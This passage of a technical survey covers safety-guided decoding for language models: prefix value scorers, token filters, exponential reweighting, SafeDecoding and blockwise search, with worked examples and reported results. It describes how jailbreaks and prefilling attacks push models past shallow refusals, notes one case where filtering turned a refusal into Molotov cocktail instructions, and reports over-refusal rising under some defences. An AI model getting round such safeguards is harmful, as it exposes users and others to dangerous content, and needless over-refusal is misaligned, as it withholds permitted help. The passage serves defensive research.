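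A year later, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave an example in which PARGS ranks prefixes wrongly. To restate it with the frozen turkey, suppose raters prefer "Leave it on a tray in the fridge" to "Leave it in the fridge", because the tray catches drips. They also prefer "Leave it in the fridge" to two different answers that begin "Leave it on the counter". The prefix "Leave it on" has won one comparison out of three against "Leave it in", so PARGS learns to score it lower by log 2, or 0.69, even though the best response begins with it.

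The low score for "Leave it on" is a fair warning if the base policy usually continues with "the counter" and nothing later will stop it. The main weakness is that the score depends on how often each continuation appears in the dataset. Adding ten more "counter" answers to the data would lower the score of "Leave it on" further without changing the model that the search is steering.

### Learning the value from completions

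Several methods train a model to estimate the value directly. FUDGE, Yang and Klein's 2021 classifier, learns from labelled texts, with every prefix given the label of the whole text. Controlled Decoding, as Rashid and colleagues describe it, lets the base model complete a prefix, scores the result with a full-response reward model, and fits the prefix's value to that score by squared error. Value augmented sampling also learns from the base model's samples but uses temporal-difference learning. The target for each prefix is the value model's current estimate one token later, and only the finished response uses the actual score. These targets are less noisy than scores from single completions, but an error in a late estimate spreads back to earlier prefixes. Since the completions come from one base model, a developer who changes the base model has to train the value model again.

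Rashid and colleagues object to the target that Controlled Decoding learns, arguing that a prefix's value should not depend on the base policy at all because the aim is to improve on that policy. In their example, one prefix leads with equal probability to the best response, which scores 6, or to a terrible one, which scores −6. Another prefix always leads to a response that scores 4. Controlled Decoding learns values of 0 and 4 for these prefixes, so it favours the second, which cannot reach the best response.

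Their alternative, FaRMA, scores a prefix by its best completion. Training alternates between comparing finished responses in the ordinary way and adjusting each prefix's score to match the highest score among its one-token extensions. If that match holds everywhere, each prefix has the score of its best completion. FaRMA scores every possible next token in a single pass, which makes it practical to take the maximum over the whole vocabulary. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a prefix of the best response never scores below any other prefix.

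Both sides are partly right under the exact rule, because the prefix it favours depends on β. At β = 1, W is about 202 for the prefix with the risky continuation and 55 for the reliable one, so q* favours the risky prefix by a factor of 3.7 before accounting for base probabilities. When β is above about 3, q* favours the reliable prefix. β log W approaches the average score when β is large and the best score when β is small. These limits correspond to Controlled Decoding and FaRMA, respectively.

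The best completion, however, works poorly as a target for a safe/unsafe scorer. Nearly every prefix has some safe ending, since even harmful instructions can be cut short by a refusal. In the bleach example, the best-completion score is 1 for both X and Y, so X stays at 70%, just as it does under masking. The exact rule still compares 20% with 90%, however small β is. Scoring by the best completion also assumes that every later choice will avoid the unsafe option. A base-policy value errs toward caution. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if a token filter uses the true values and keeps running, the chance of a safe ending is at least as high as that value.

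The experiments are less tidy than the theory. Rashid and colleagues measured the average reward of responses in both papers, using separate full-response reward models that had not guided the decoding. The models and scales differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column mean anything:

| Method | Summaries, 2024 | Dialogue, 2024 | Summaries, 2025 | Dialogue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
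| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| FaRMA | – | – | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | – | – |

The standard errors run from 0.12 to 0.33, so many of the gaps are too small to interpret. PARGS clearly beats ARGS only on the 2024 summaries, and FaRMA clearly beats PARGS only on the 2025 summaries. ARGS beats unguided sampling in every column, so its prefix scores contain useful information, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. Controlled Decoding does worse than ARGS each time, although its target is better founded. Perhaps values are hard to learn from noisy completions, or the baseline needed more tuning.

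Best-of-10, which scores only finished responses, did far better than PARGS on dialogue. It also scored higher on a third task, general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset, with 1.15 to PARGS's 0.21. In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-4, PARGS lost to best-of-10 more than half the time on both of those tasks, though it won 55% of the comparisons on summaries. The dialogue data mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and none of these experiments measured harm separately, so they are only indirect evidence for using these scorers as safety filters.

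### Probes and aligned models as scorers

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, or hidden states, as the model writes. The model has already computed them, so a probe adds little work. Einbinder and colleagues use a three-layer network that turns one hidden state into one number. They trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled responses each, depending on the dataset. A language model judged whether each finished response was safe, and they gave every token in the response that label.

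The probe learns to forecast because each prefix gets the label of its finished response, even when the opening words are harmless. If 100 sampled responses begin with "Gently" and 20 of them end safely, that prefix gets 20 safe labels and 80 unsafe ones. A probe trained with the standard classification loss minimizes its error by predicting a 20% chance of a safe ending, which is the prefix's value. PARGS also labels prefixes by their full responses, but the probe differs in using absolute judgments rather than comparisons and in training on responses from the model that the search will steer.

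Their experiments used a modified loss, though. Unsafe responses were rare, so they gave unsafe labels more than twice the weight of safe ones and emphasized hard examples. They also penalized abrupt changes between neighbouring tokens. The class weights alone would turn a true 90% probability of safety into 79% and a true 20% into 10%. This preserves the ranking of prefixes but distorts the ratios between them. In the bleach example, the exact rule would then give X 22% instead of 34%. Einbinder and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probe's output with a threshold that they set on held-out responses.

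A base policy and a fine-tuned version of it can also serve as a prefix scorer. If fine-tuning had produced exactly q*, the fine-tuned model's probability for a token divided by the base policy's would equal W after the token divided by W before it. Adding up the logarithms of these ratios along a prefix gives log W for the prefix minus log W for the prompt alone. The prompt's term is the same for all candidates, so the sum ranks prefixes by how promising they are. Qiu and colleagues apply this in TreeBoN using a model fine-tuned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on human preferences without a separate reward model. They give early tokens more weight than later ones.

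They tested the DPO score against an ordinary reward model in the same tree search and had GPT-4 compare the results with best-of-128. With a limit of 192 tokens per response, the reward-model version won 51% of comparisons and the DPO version won 64%. At 384 tokens the figures were 52% and 62%, but at 768 tokens the DPO version no longer had an advantage (53% and 51%). Better foresight may not explain all of the gain, because at 192 tokens an unweighted DPO score won 65% when they used it only to choose among finished responses, without tree search. The DPO score can only compare prefixes of the same length, and it is only as good as the fine-tuned model, which in practice is never exactly q*.

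### How well do early scores predict final ones?

Speculative rejection, Sun and colleagues' method for abandoning weak candidates early, depends on a correlation between partial and final scores. Qiu and colleagues found "barely any correlation" between them, but Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, found a correlation that rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third.

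| | Qiu and colleagues | Quamar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | near zero | 0.51, rising to 0.97 |
| Scorer | 7-billion-parameter Llama reward model | 0.3-billion-parameter DeBERTa reward model |
| Prompts | one general instruction | 50 from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset |
| Maximum length | 192 tokens | 128 tokens (default setting) |
| Share of response seen | one third | one quarter, rising to three quarters |

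Much of the correlation between early and final scores comes from the text they share. Suppose that each quarter of a response adds an independent amount to the score, with the same spread, so that the early score cannot predict the rest. The correlation with the final score would still be 0.50 after one quarter and 0.87 after three. The 0.51 after the first block is therefore about what a scorer would get with no ability to predict later blocks. The 0.97 after three blocks is higher than this simple model predicts, perhaps because later blocks matter less. Quamar and colleagues found that scores varied over 75% less between candidates for the fourth block than between candidates for the first.

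By the same calculation, a scorer that cannot predict the rest of the response should reach 0.58 after a third of it, but the Llama reward model fell far below that. Its score fluctuated from token to token, apparently depending on where the text happened to stop. Qiu and colleagues tried cutting only at points where the language model was uncertain about the next token, which often mark the end of a unit of meaning, but this helped only slightly. They used a single prompt, so the result shows that prefix scores can fail badly but does not establish that they usually do.

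The choice of scorer must matter too, though not because one of them was trained on prefixes. Quamar and colleagues call theirs a process reward model, which normally means a model that judges intermediate steps, but they say it was trained on human preference datasets, which usually compare finished texts. The prompts may matter more. When a request is harmful, the first few words of the response often reveal whether the model is refusing, which largely determines the final score. Responses to general instructions don't have a similar early indicator.

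The higher figures also call for caution because Quamar and colleagues leave it unclear whether they computed the correlation within each prompt or across all 50. Some prompts get low scores whatever the model writes, and that alone would produce a correlation across prompts. That correlation doesn't help a search, which only compares candidates for the same prompt.

The reported Kendall's τ rose from 0.42 after the first block to 0.84 after the third. This statistic is the share of pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Taken at face value, these values mean that the first block's score ranks the eventual winner of a pair higher 71% of the time, and the third block's score does so 92% of the time. By the third block, three quarters of the response has been generated, so little computation can be saved and little of the text can still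 be steered. A developer who wants to discard candidates early should measure this agreement among responses to the same prompt, using the same scorer and cutting point as the planned search.

### Looking ahead

A program can estimate a prefix's value using rollouts, without training a model to predict endings. In each rollout, the base policy finishes the prefix, and the scorer judges only the complete response. The average score over several rollouts is the estimate. In the bleach example, four rollouts per prefix are enough to put Y above X 98% of the time. Smaller differences need more rollouts, and separating a value of 0.90 from one of 0.95 takes around 200 per prefix.

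The bigger problem is the computation needed to do this for every token. For a 200-token response with ten candidates at each step and four rollouts per candidate, the program would generate about 800,000 tokens, or 4,000 times as many as the user receives. Controlled Decoding therefore runs its rollouts in advance to train a value model. Rollouts are also unreliable for graded scores when β is small, because a few rare, high-scoring completions dominate the average of exp(s/β), and a small sample will usually miss them.

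Sequential Monte Carlo deals with local renormalization by working on many partial responses at once. The program extends and weights each one, then resamples, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones. In the bleach example, about 70 of 100 partial responses would initially have X and 30 would have Y. Weighting them by their values, 0.2 and 0.9, and resampling back to 100 leaves about 34 with X and 66 with Y, as exact conditioning requires.

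Resampling helps even when the program cannot predict which unfinished responses will become unsafe. Suppose it gives all 100 equal weight after the first token and can identify the unsafe ones only at the second. About 14 of those with X and 27 of those with Y survive, and resampling from these 41 again gives 34% X and 66% Y. Masking keeps X at 70% because it repairs each response separately, whereas resampling lets a safe response that begins with Y replace an unsafe one that began with X. However, the computation spent on the other 59 responses is wasted. If harm appears late in a long response, very few may survive, and most of the final set will be copies of those few.

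Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, reduces this waste by learning functions, called twists, that estimate how promising a prefix is. The twists serve as W. According to Rashid and colleagues, the method approximates q*, and Zhao and colleagues focused on using it to estimate Z(x). For a safe/unsafe scorer, Z(x) measures the base policy's coverage of safe responses. An inaccurate twist makes the method less efficient, but with enough partial responses the later weights correct for it, whereas a decoder that follows a single response has no such correction.

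In 2024, Park and colleagues addressed local renormalization in the generation of code and structured data, where programs often mask every token that would break a formal grammar. As with the safety mask, this guarantees valid output but distorts the probabilities. Their method, grammar-aligned decoding, corrects the distortion over repeated draws. It starts by assuming that every permitted prefix will lead to valid output. Each time it passes through a prefix, it records how much probability the mask removed there and lowers the estimated chance of valid output for that prefix and the ones before it.

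In the bleach example, both X and Y would start with an estimated value of 1, and the program would update these estimates from its draws, without a trained value model. The first draw, through X, shows that 80% of the continuations are unsafe, so the estimate for X falls to 0.2 and its probability falls from 70% to 32%. After a draw through Y, the estimate for Y falls to 0.9, and the probability of X rises to the exact figure of 34%.

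This works because a grammar checker can determine with certainty which next tokens are invalid. A safety scorer cannot judge a single token with certainty, so its errors would carry over into the estimates. The corrections also apply only to prefixes that come up again, and two long answers to the same prompt seldom share more than their first few words, so the method would mainly correct estimates for the openings of responses.

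## Filtering and reweighting candidate tokens

A prefix scorer scores each candidate next token, and the decoder combines this score with the token's base probability. It can add the two, multiply the probability by a function of the score, or ban tokens that score too low. These rules differ in how the scorer's mistakes affect the output and in how often they change answers that were already safe.

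### Adding a reward to each token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, consider only the k most probable next tokens. They run a reward model on the prefix with each of these tokens added, and compute

$$\text{score}(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w \, r(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

The score for a candidate token v combines the base model's output, LM, with a reward r weighted by w. The greedy version appends the token with the highest score. A stochastic version samples a token with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a temperature.

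Later papers interpret LM in different ways. Rashid and colleagues use the logarithm of the token's probability, and Einbinder and colleagues use the probability itself. The choice matters for rare tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and another has one in a million. With logarithms, the rare token scores 13.7 lower before the reward is added, so it needs a very large reward to be chosen. With plain probabilities, it scores only 0.9 lower, and the top-k limit is mainly what keeps such tokens out of the text.

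In the bleach example, "Gently" has probability 0.7 and value 0.2, and "Poisonous" has probability 0.3 and value 0.9. If greedy ARGS scores each token by its log probability plus w times its value, it always picks "Gently" when w is below 1.21 and "Poisonous" when w is above it, so no setting of w gives a mixture of the two.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 rated ARGS responses at least as good as those from greedy decoding in 64% of comparisons. The figure was only 54–55% against two ordinary sampling methods, and because ties count in favour of ARGS, its gain over sampling is small at best. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline because it tends to repeat itself. In reply to a question about a Christmas light show, it produced three questions about how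 many strings of lights the user wanted to connect.

The reported average reward is also 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. That percentage is hard to interpret, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. The same reward model both guided the decoding and measured the gain.

As the weight w increased, the average reward rose and then fell, and at large weights the responses became less related to the prompt. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term reward. In a translation test by Rashid and colleagues, ARGS scored 29.4 on a standard quality measure, compared with 31.7 for greedy decoding, though the margins of error were larger than the gap. The right weight depends on the task and the reward model's scale. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses w = 0.5 for ARGS on two safety benchmarks and w = 1 on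 HH-RLHF.

### Multiplying by an exponential

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, also score the top k tokens, but they multiply each token's probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$q(v) \propto \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \exp(\rho(v)/\beta)$$

The reward ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller β steers the output more strongly. Stochastic ARGS follows the same rule if LM is a log probability and τ is 1, so the practical difference is the scorer. Deng and Raffel trained a small GPT-2 model on two million human comments with toxicity ratings. It learns to predict the whole comment's rating from every prefix, with errors on later prefixes weighted more heavily. The model reads only from left to right, so it can store its earlier computations and process just the new token. With the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as the base model, this scorer added about 3% to the computation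 needed for decoding.

On GPT-2 Large, the method gave a better tradeoff between toxicity and fluency than the other decoding methods tested, and it matched methods that retrain the model. The continuations were at most 20 tokens long, and toxicity in such short text depends largely on word choice. The result is weak evidence of how the method would handle long answers that are polite throughout but dangerous as a whole.

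Controlled Decoding uses the same exponential with a value function in place of the reward. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, derive it by asking which next-token distribution q maximizes the expected value minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. If q̂ is the distribution proportional to π exp(V/β), and Z is the sum that normalizes it, the objective can be rewritten as

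$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[V] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \hat{q})$$

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals q̂. The rule is therefore optimal for a single step, assuming the base policy generates all later tokens, but not for whole responses.

Mudgal and colleagues trained one value model by fitting each prefix's value to the scores of sampled responses. They trained another version, CD-Q, by fitting each prefix's value to the average of the model's own estimates one token later, weighted by the base policy's probabilities. CD-Q can therefore learn from responses that another model wrote. A CD-Q scorer trained for one PaLM 2 model also worked on two larger ones, so changing the base model does not always require retraining the scorer.

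When the goal was to write longer responses, token-level control got more reward for a given KL divergence than fine-tuning did. It brought little improvement for helpfulness and harmlessness, where the scorers were much worse. On finished responses, they picked the one people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them and 50% for guessing. The same scorers helped substantially when used to choose between blocks of several tokens, so their noise doesn't fully explain the weak token-level result. Two candidates that differ by one token probably have similar values, so noise can easily reverse their order.

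Another safety weakness of exponential reweighting is that it only compares candidates with one another. If every candidate has a 5% chance of a safe ending, the exponential factors cancel and the decoder follows the base policy, however small β is.

### Filtering by value

Value-filtered decoding, from Einbinder and colleagues, uses an absolute standard. It bans every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the rest:

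$$\pi_c(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \mathbf{1}\{V(x, y_{\le t}) \ge c\}}{Z_c}$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 for tokens that pass and 0 for the rest, and Z_c is the total base probability of the passing tokens. The filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy at that step, log(1/Z_c), of any distribution that avoids the banned tokens. If every token passes, the divergence is zero and the decoder behaves exactly like the base model.

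The program doesn't need to score the whole vocabulary:

1. Draw one token from the base policy and estimate the value of the prefix with that token added.
2. If the estimate is at least c, append the token.
3. Otherwise draw K − 1 more tokens and append the first that passes.
4. If none passes, append the one with the highest estimate.
5. Repeat until the response ends.

A token accepted in step 2 or 3 is an exact sample from the filtered distribution. If all K draws fail, step 4 appends a token the filter has just rejected. Einbinder and colleagues use K = 40, which is ample if passing tokens have 10% of the probability, since all 40 draws then fail only 1.5% of the time. If passing tokens have 1% of the probability, which can happen under a jailbreak, all 40 draws fail 67% of the time.

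### Why filtering cannot lower expected safety

If the values are exact and some token passes at every step, the filtered policy is at least as safe as the base policy on every prompt. The proof works backwards from the end of the response, where the two policies have the same value because a finished response is either safe or unsafe. One token earlier, the base policy's value is the average of the values of its possible next tokens. The filter removes only tokens with values below c, which cannot lower this average. If the average is at least c, every removed token is below it, and if the average is less than c, every remaining token is above it. Repeating the argument for each earlier token extends the result to the whole response. Once a token has passed the filter, the chance of a safe ending is also at least c.

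Exponential reweighting also satisfies the first part of this guarantee, because it moves probability toward tokens with higher values, which raises the average at each step, and the same backward argument applies. Greedy ARGS does not satisfy it. With a small w, it always picks "Gently" in the bleach example, which lowers the chance of a safe answer from 41% to 20% if the base policy writes the rest.

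### How often it disrupts a safe response

The filter's more distinctive guarantee concerns unnecessary interventions. Some responses that would have ended safely pass through a risky-looking prefix on the way, and the filter blocks them there. For a prompt that the base policy answers safely with probability p, Einbinder and colleagues prove that

$$P(V \text{ falls below } c \text{ at some point} \mid \text{response is safe}) \le \frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

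The proof tracks how many times more probable the current prefix is among unsafe responses than among safe ones. This ratio starts at 1, and its average over safe responses stays at 1 as the text grows. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity with this property ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. By Bayes' rule, the value drops below c exactly when the ratio exceeds (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), so the bound is the reciprocal of that level.

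In the bleach example p is 0.41. At c = 0.25 the filter bans "Gently", whose value is 0.2. Safe responses that begin with "Gently" have a total probability of 0.14, so the filter disrupts 0.14/0.41 = 34% of safe responses, and the bound is 48%. Lowering c to 0.15 lets "Gently" through, and the filter acts only at the second token:

| | c = 0.15 | c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Does "Gently" pass? | Yes | No |
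| Safe responses disrupted | 0% | 34% |
| Bound on disruption | 25% | 48% |
| KL divergence from the base policy | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| Unsafe output, exact values | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe output, if the filter misses one in ten unsafe second tokens | 20% | 1% |

If the values are exact, the higher threshold only makes things worse, because the filter would have caught every unsafe ending one token later. The higher threshold does protect against later mistakes, because it keeps the response away from the branch where most endings are unsafe.

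The bound is most informative for prompts that the base model handles well. At c = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the filter disrupts at most 0.34% of safe responses. At p = 0.1, the formula gives 300%, which is uninformative because the share can't exceed 100% anyway.

### Setting the threshold with an imperfect scorer

The proof fails for estimated values, because their average can change as the base policy writes. Einbinder and colleagues therefore choose c by conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a cutoff from held-out examples. They collect base policy responses that the judge labelled safe and record each response's lowest estimated value. The filter would have interfered with a response only if this minimum was below c. They pick the largest c that keeps the share of responses with minimums below c under a chosen limit α, with a small correction for sample size. With 860 safe responses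 and α = 5%, c would be the 43rd-lowest minimum.

If new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts, the chance of disrupting a safe response is at most α, however bad the scorer is. But a bad scorer forces c down, so the filter catches fewer unsafe responses. The limit α is an average over prompts, so the filter could disrupt safe responses to medical or security questions that sound dangerous at a rate far above α, while almost never disrupting responses to ordinary requests.

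Errors in the estimated values also affect which tokens the filter bans. If every estimate is within η of the true value, the filter can wrongly ban or allow only tokens whose true value is within η of c. With exponential reweighting, an error in any token's value can change the probabilities, but the change is smooth and misplaces at most tanh(η/(2β)) of the next-token probability. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.25, this limit is about 20%.

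Either rule can perform better. In the bleach example with c = 0.5, errors of 0.1 do not affect the filter, because both first tokens are far from the threshold. With c = 0.25, an estimate of 0.3 for "Gently" lets it through, and 70% of the probability goes to a token that should have none. Values this close to the threshold may be common in practice. Most tokens change the value only slightly, so when a response's value falls to near the threshold, many of its candidate tokens will have values near it too.

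### What the experiments found

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, with prompts from HH-RLHF and the safety datasets BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared it with ordinary decoding, ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, which accepts candidates with a probability that depends on how far they fall below a rising target. All the methods used the same value estimator. The filter's responses were the most similar to the base model's. Its tradeoff between safety and helpfulness was comparable to the other methods' or better, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it had no advantage.

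The baselines did not include best-of-n, a serious omission given how well it did in Chittepu and colleagues' tests. The experiments support filtering over other token-level rules, but not over sampling whole responses.

The detailed results show what the limit on interventions costs. Without the filter, 84% of responses on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails were harmless. With K = 40:

| Limit α | HH-RLHF: unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | BeaverTails: unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
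|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 50% | 85% | 87% | 57% |
| 25% | 64% | 90% | 48% | 69% | 86% | 56% |
| 45% | 44% | 94% | 45% | 48% | 90% | 56% |
| 65% | 31% | 96% | 43% | 31% | 93% | 51% |
| 85% | 13% | 96% | 42% | 15% | 95% | 47% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. At α = 5%, the filter left most responses unchanged and made no measurable difference to safety. On HH-RLHF, it changed 17% of all responses. The calibration allows safe responses to account for only about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so the filter must have changed roughly three quarters of the unsafe responses. The replacements were apparently often unsafe too. A low threshold c permits this because the filter accepts any token with a value just above it. The larger safety gains came at settings where the filter changed more than half of all responses.

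Some loss of helpfulness is expected on these datasets even if the filter works as intended, because the judge's instructions count compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful. A more serious problem is that the same Llama model, with the same safety instructions, labelled the probe's training data and graded the final responses. The model agreed with the researchers on 91% of a balanced sample, and the filter may have learned some of the model's mistakes.

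To test robustness, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the value estimates, in multiples of their normal variation along a response. The percentages of harmless responses, at four of the five noise levels, were:

| Dataset | Method | No noise | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Value filter | 93.5 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| | Controlled Decoding | 90.5 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
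| PKU-SafeRLHF | Value filter | 93.5 | 91.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| | Controlled Decoding | 79.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | Value filter | 92.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| | Controlled Decoding | 88.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

The filter was ahead in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level, but it already led on every dataset before noise was added, and most of the gaps on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are within the margin of error. How much each method loses as noise increases is a better measure of robustness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter lost 6 points at the highest noise level and Controlled Decoding lost none, though Controlled Decoding ran at the weakest steering tested (β = 5), which gives errors little influence. The test shows that the filter tolerates noise well, but not that it tolerates noise better than exponential reweighting.

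### Comparing the model with a safety-tuned copy

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) raises the probability of words that begin a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", without using a value function. Xu, Jiang and colleagues noticed that these words are usually still among the top candidates when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely first word.

They first make an "expert" copy of the model. They give the original model 36 harmful requests, use GPT-4 to keep only the responses that refuse, and fine-tune the copy on those refusals. At each decoding step, both models rank their next tokens. The program takes the top k from each list and increases k until the two lists share a minimum number of tokens. It then gives each shared token the weight

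$$P(v) \propto \pi(v) + a \, (\pi'(v) - \pi(v))$$

where π′ is the expert's probability and a sets the strength. Suppose a jailbreak gives "Sure" 90% and "I" 2%, while the expert gives them 10% and 80%. With a = 0.5 the weights are 0.50 and 0.41, so the model still complies more often than not. With a = 2 the weight for "Sure" is negative, which an implementation has to treat as zero, and "I" wins outright. On a harmless request the two models should mostly agree, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

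In SafeDecoding, Xu and colleagues apply this reweighting only to the first few tokens and then return to ordinary decoding. Using it throughout would make responses too cautious and require running two models for the entire response. Across five models and six jailbreaks, SafeDecoding reduced attack success more than six other defences did, with little extra computation. The method assumes that the opening words largely determine whether the model will comply.

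### How much the opening decides

Good evidence from ordinary chat models supports that assumption. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that standard safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. It argues that attacks would be harder if developers protected those positions during later fine-tuning.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found something similar in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They measured how strongly the models' activations pointed in a direction associated with refusal. While a reasoning model read a harmful request, its refusal signal stayed fairly close to that of an ordinary chat model from the same family, but it dropped sharply at the first generated token.

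They then forced the response to begin with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety". On a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 49% to 20% for one model and from 37% to 4% for another. Forcing eight tokens ("Let's think about safety first.") worked slightly less well, with rates of 25% and 11%. The first token therefore affects the outcome but does not determine it. The reasoning models usually began with words like "Okay" or "Alright" even when they went on to refuse, so a scorer that treats an agreeable opening as compliance would misjudge those refusals.

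Yang and colleagues also trained an artificial token to insert at that position. For the second model, the token reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests to 2%, but an optimized jailbreak still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%. Over-refusal rose from 5% to 12% for the second model and from 13% to 37% for the first.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked models' hidden states during successful jailbreaks. The states started close to those of harmless conversations and drifted toward those of harmful ones as the model wrote. Vicuna-7B's states entered the harmful region almost immediately, while Llama-2-7B's took more than 37 tokens. A defence that stops after the first few tokens would miss the change in Llama-2-7B.

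A model's activations seem to contain the information needed to detect a harmful response partway through. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and reads the activations at that point. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to separate as the responses got longer. The signal was much weaker at ordinary tokens, which suggests that probes reading only those tokens, such as Einbinder and colleagues', could be improved.

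The way developers train models also seems to concentrate safety in the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) ordered the training examples from easy to hard and measured how strongly the model suppressed each token of an unsafe response. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 under standard training and 9.0 under the easy-to-hard order. The models trained in this order also resisted prefilling attacks better.

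### How token-level steering goes wrong

Blocking a harmless word can make a safe answer unsafe. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to make Molotov cocktails, and the base model replies that it does not condone them "or any other destructive devices" before suggesting safer topics. With α = 25%, the filter rejects "other". The response instead continues with "illegal or dangerous items", followed by a disclaimer about educational purposes and a description of how to make a Molotov cocktail. Each token in the new response passed the filter or came from the fallback, yet the response was worse than the original. The guarantee that filtering cannot lower safety holds only on average and with exact values, so it does not prevent cases like this.

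Repeated small changes can also damage the writing. Each replacement becomes part of the prefix, so the base model has to continue from text it would have been unlikely to produce. If the filter removes 5% of the probability at every step, the KL divergence after 200 tokens is about 10. Mudgal and colleagues restricted their comparisons to divergences below 10 because they saw clear signs of overfitting beyond that. Even fluent text can fail to address the question. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the filtered model offered advice on jewelry appraisal.

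Finally, the filter may reject every candidate. With exact values, once a token has passed, at least one continuation must be as good as the prefix, so the filter could fail only if the K draws missed it. Estimated values don't guarantee this, so all the candidates can fail. On HH-RLHF at α = 85%, about 70% of responses used the fallback, and increasing K from 10 to 80 made no difference. In the other settings the rate was below 10%.

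When all k candidates are bad, ARGS and exponential reweighting still select one and continue generating. A filter instead leaves an empty set, so the developer can detect the problem and decide how to handle it. Appending the least bad token keeps the text flowing but may lead the response further into dangerous content. Stopping to refuse is safer, but an abrupt refusal mid-answer is awkward for the user, who may already have read the first half.

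## Searching with segments, beams and backtracking

Segments of several tokens give the scorer more to judge than single tokens do. They also let a search combine the good parts of different candidates, which best-of-n cannot do. For the 60-sentence responses with a 5% risk in each sentence, best-of-8 found a safe response only 31% of the time. If the program draws two candidates for each sentence and keeps a safe one if there is one, the whole response is safe 86% of the time, while generating only a quarter as much text. This assumes that the scorer is perfect and that each sentence's risk doesn't depend on earlier sentences, which is seldom true of a jailbroken model.

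### Blockwise best-of-n

Mudgal and colleagues also use the value function from Controlled Decoding to choose between blocks of tokens:

1. Draw K continuations of M tokens each from the base policy.
2. Score the prefix with each continuation added.
3. Append the continuation with the highest score and discard the others.
4. Repeat until an accepted block ends the response.

If M covers the whole response, this is ordinary best-of-n with n = K. The table shows the effect of smaller blocks for a 256-token response with K = 4 and a speed of 50 tokens per second. The program generates 1,024 tokens in every row.

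| Block length M | Choices made | Prefixes scored | Limit on KL divergence | Wait for first text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1,024 | 163 | 0.02 s |
| 16 | 16 | 64 | 10.2 | 0.3 s |
| 64 | 4 | 16 | 2.5 | 1.3 s |
| 256 | 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 5.1 s |

The KL limit is the best-of-n limit multiplied by the number of blocks. It is very loose for single-token blocks, where several of the four draws are often the same. The waiting times don't include scoring.

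Smaller blocks make the search more powerful. Best-of-4 over whole responses can make a response at most four times as likely, but choosing among four candidate blocks sixteen times in a row can make it up to about four billion times as likely. This helps when a safe response requires many slightly unlikely steps, but not when a jailbreak almost completely determines the first block, because the program still has only four chances to find a different opening. The scorer can also make a mistake at each of the sixteen choices.

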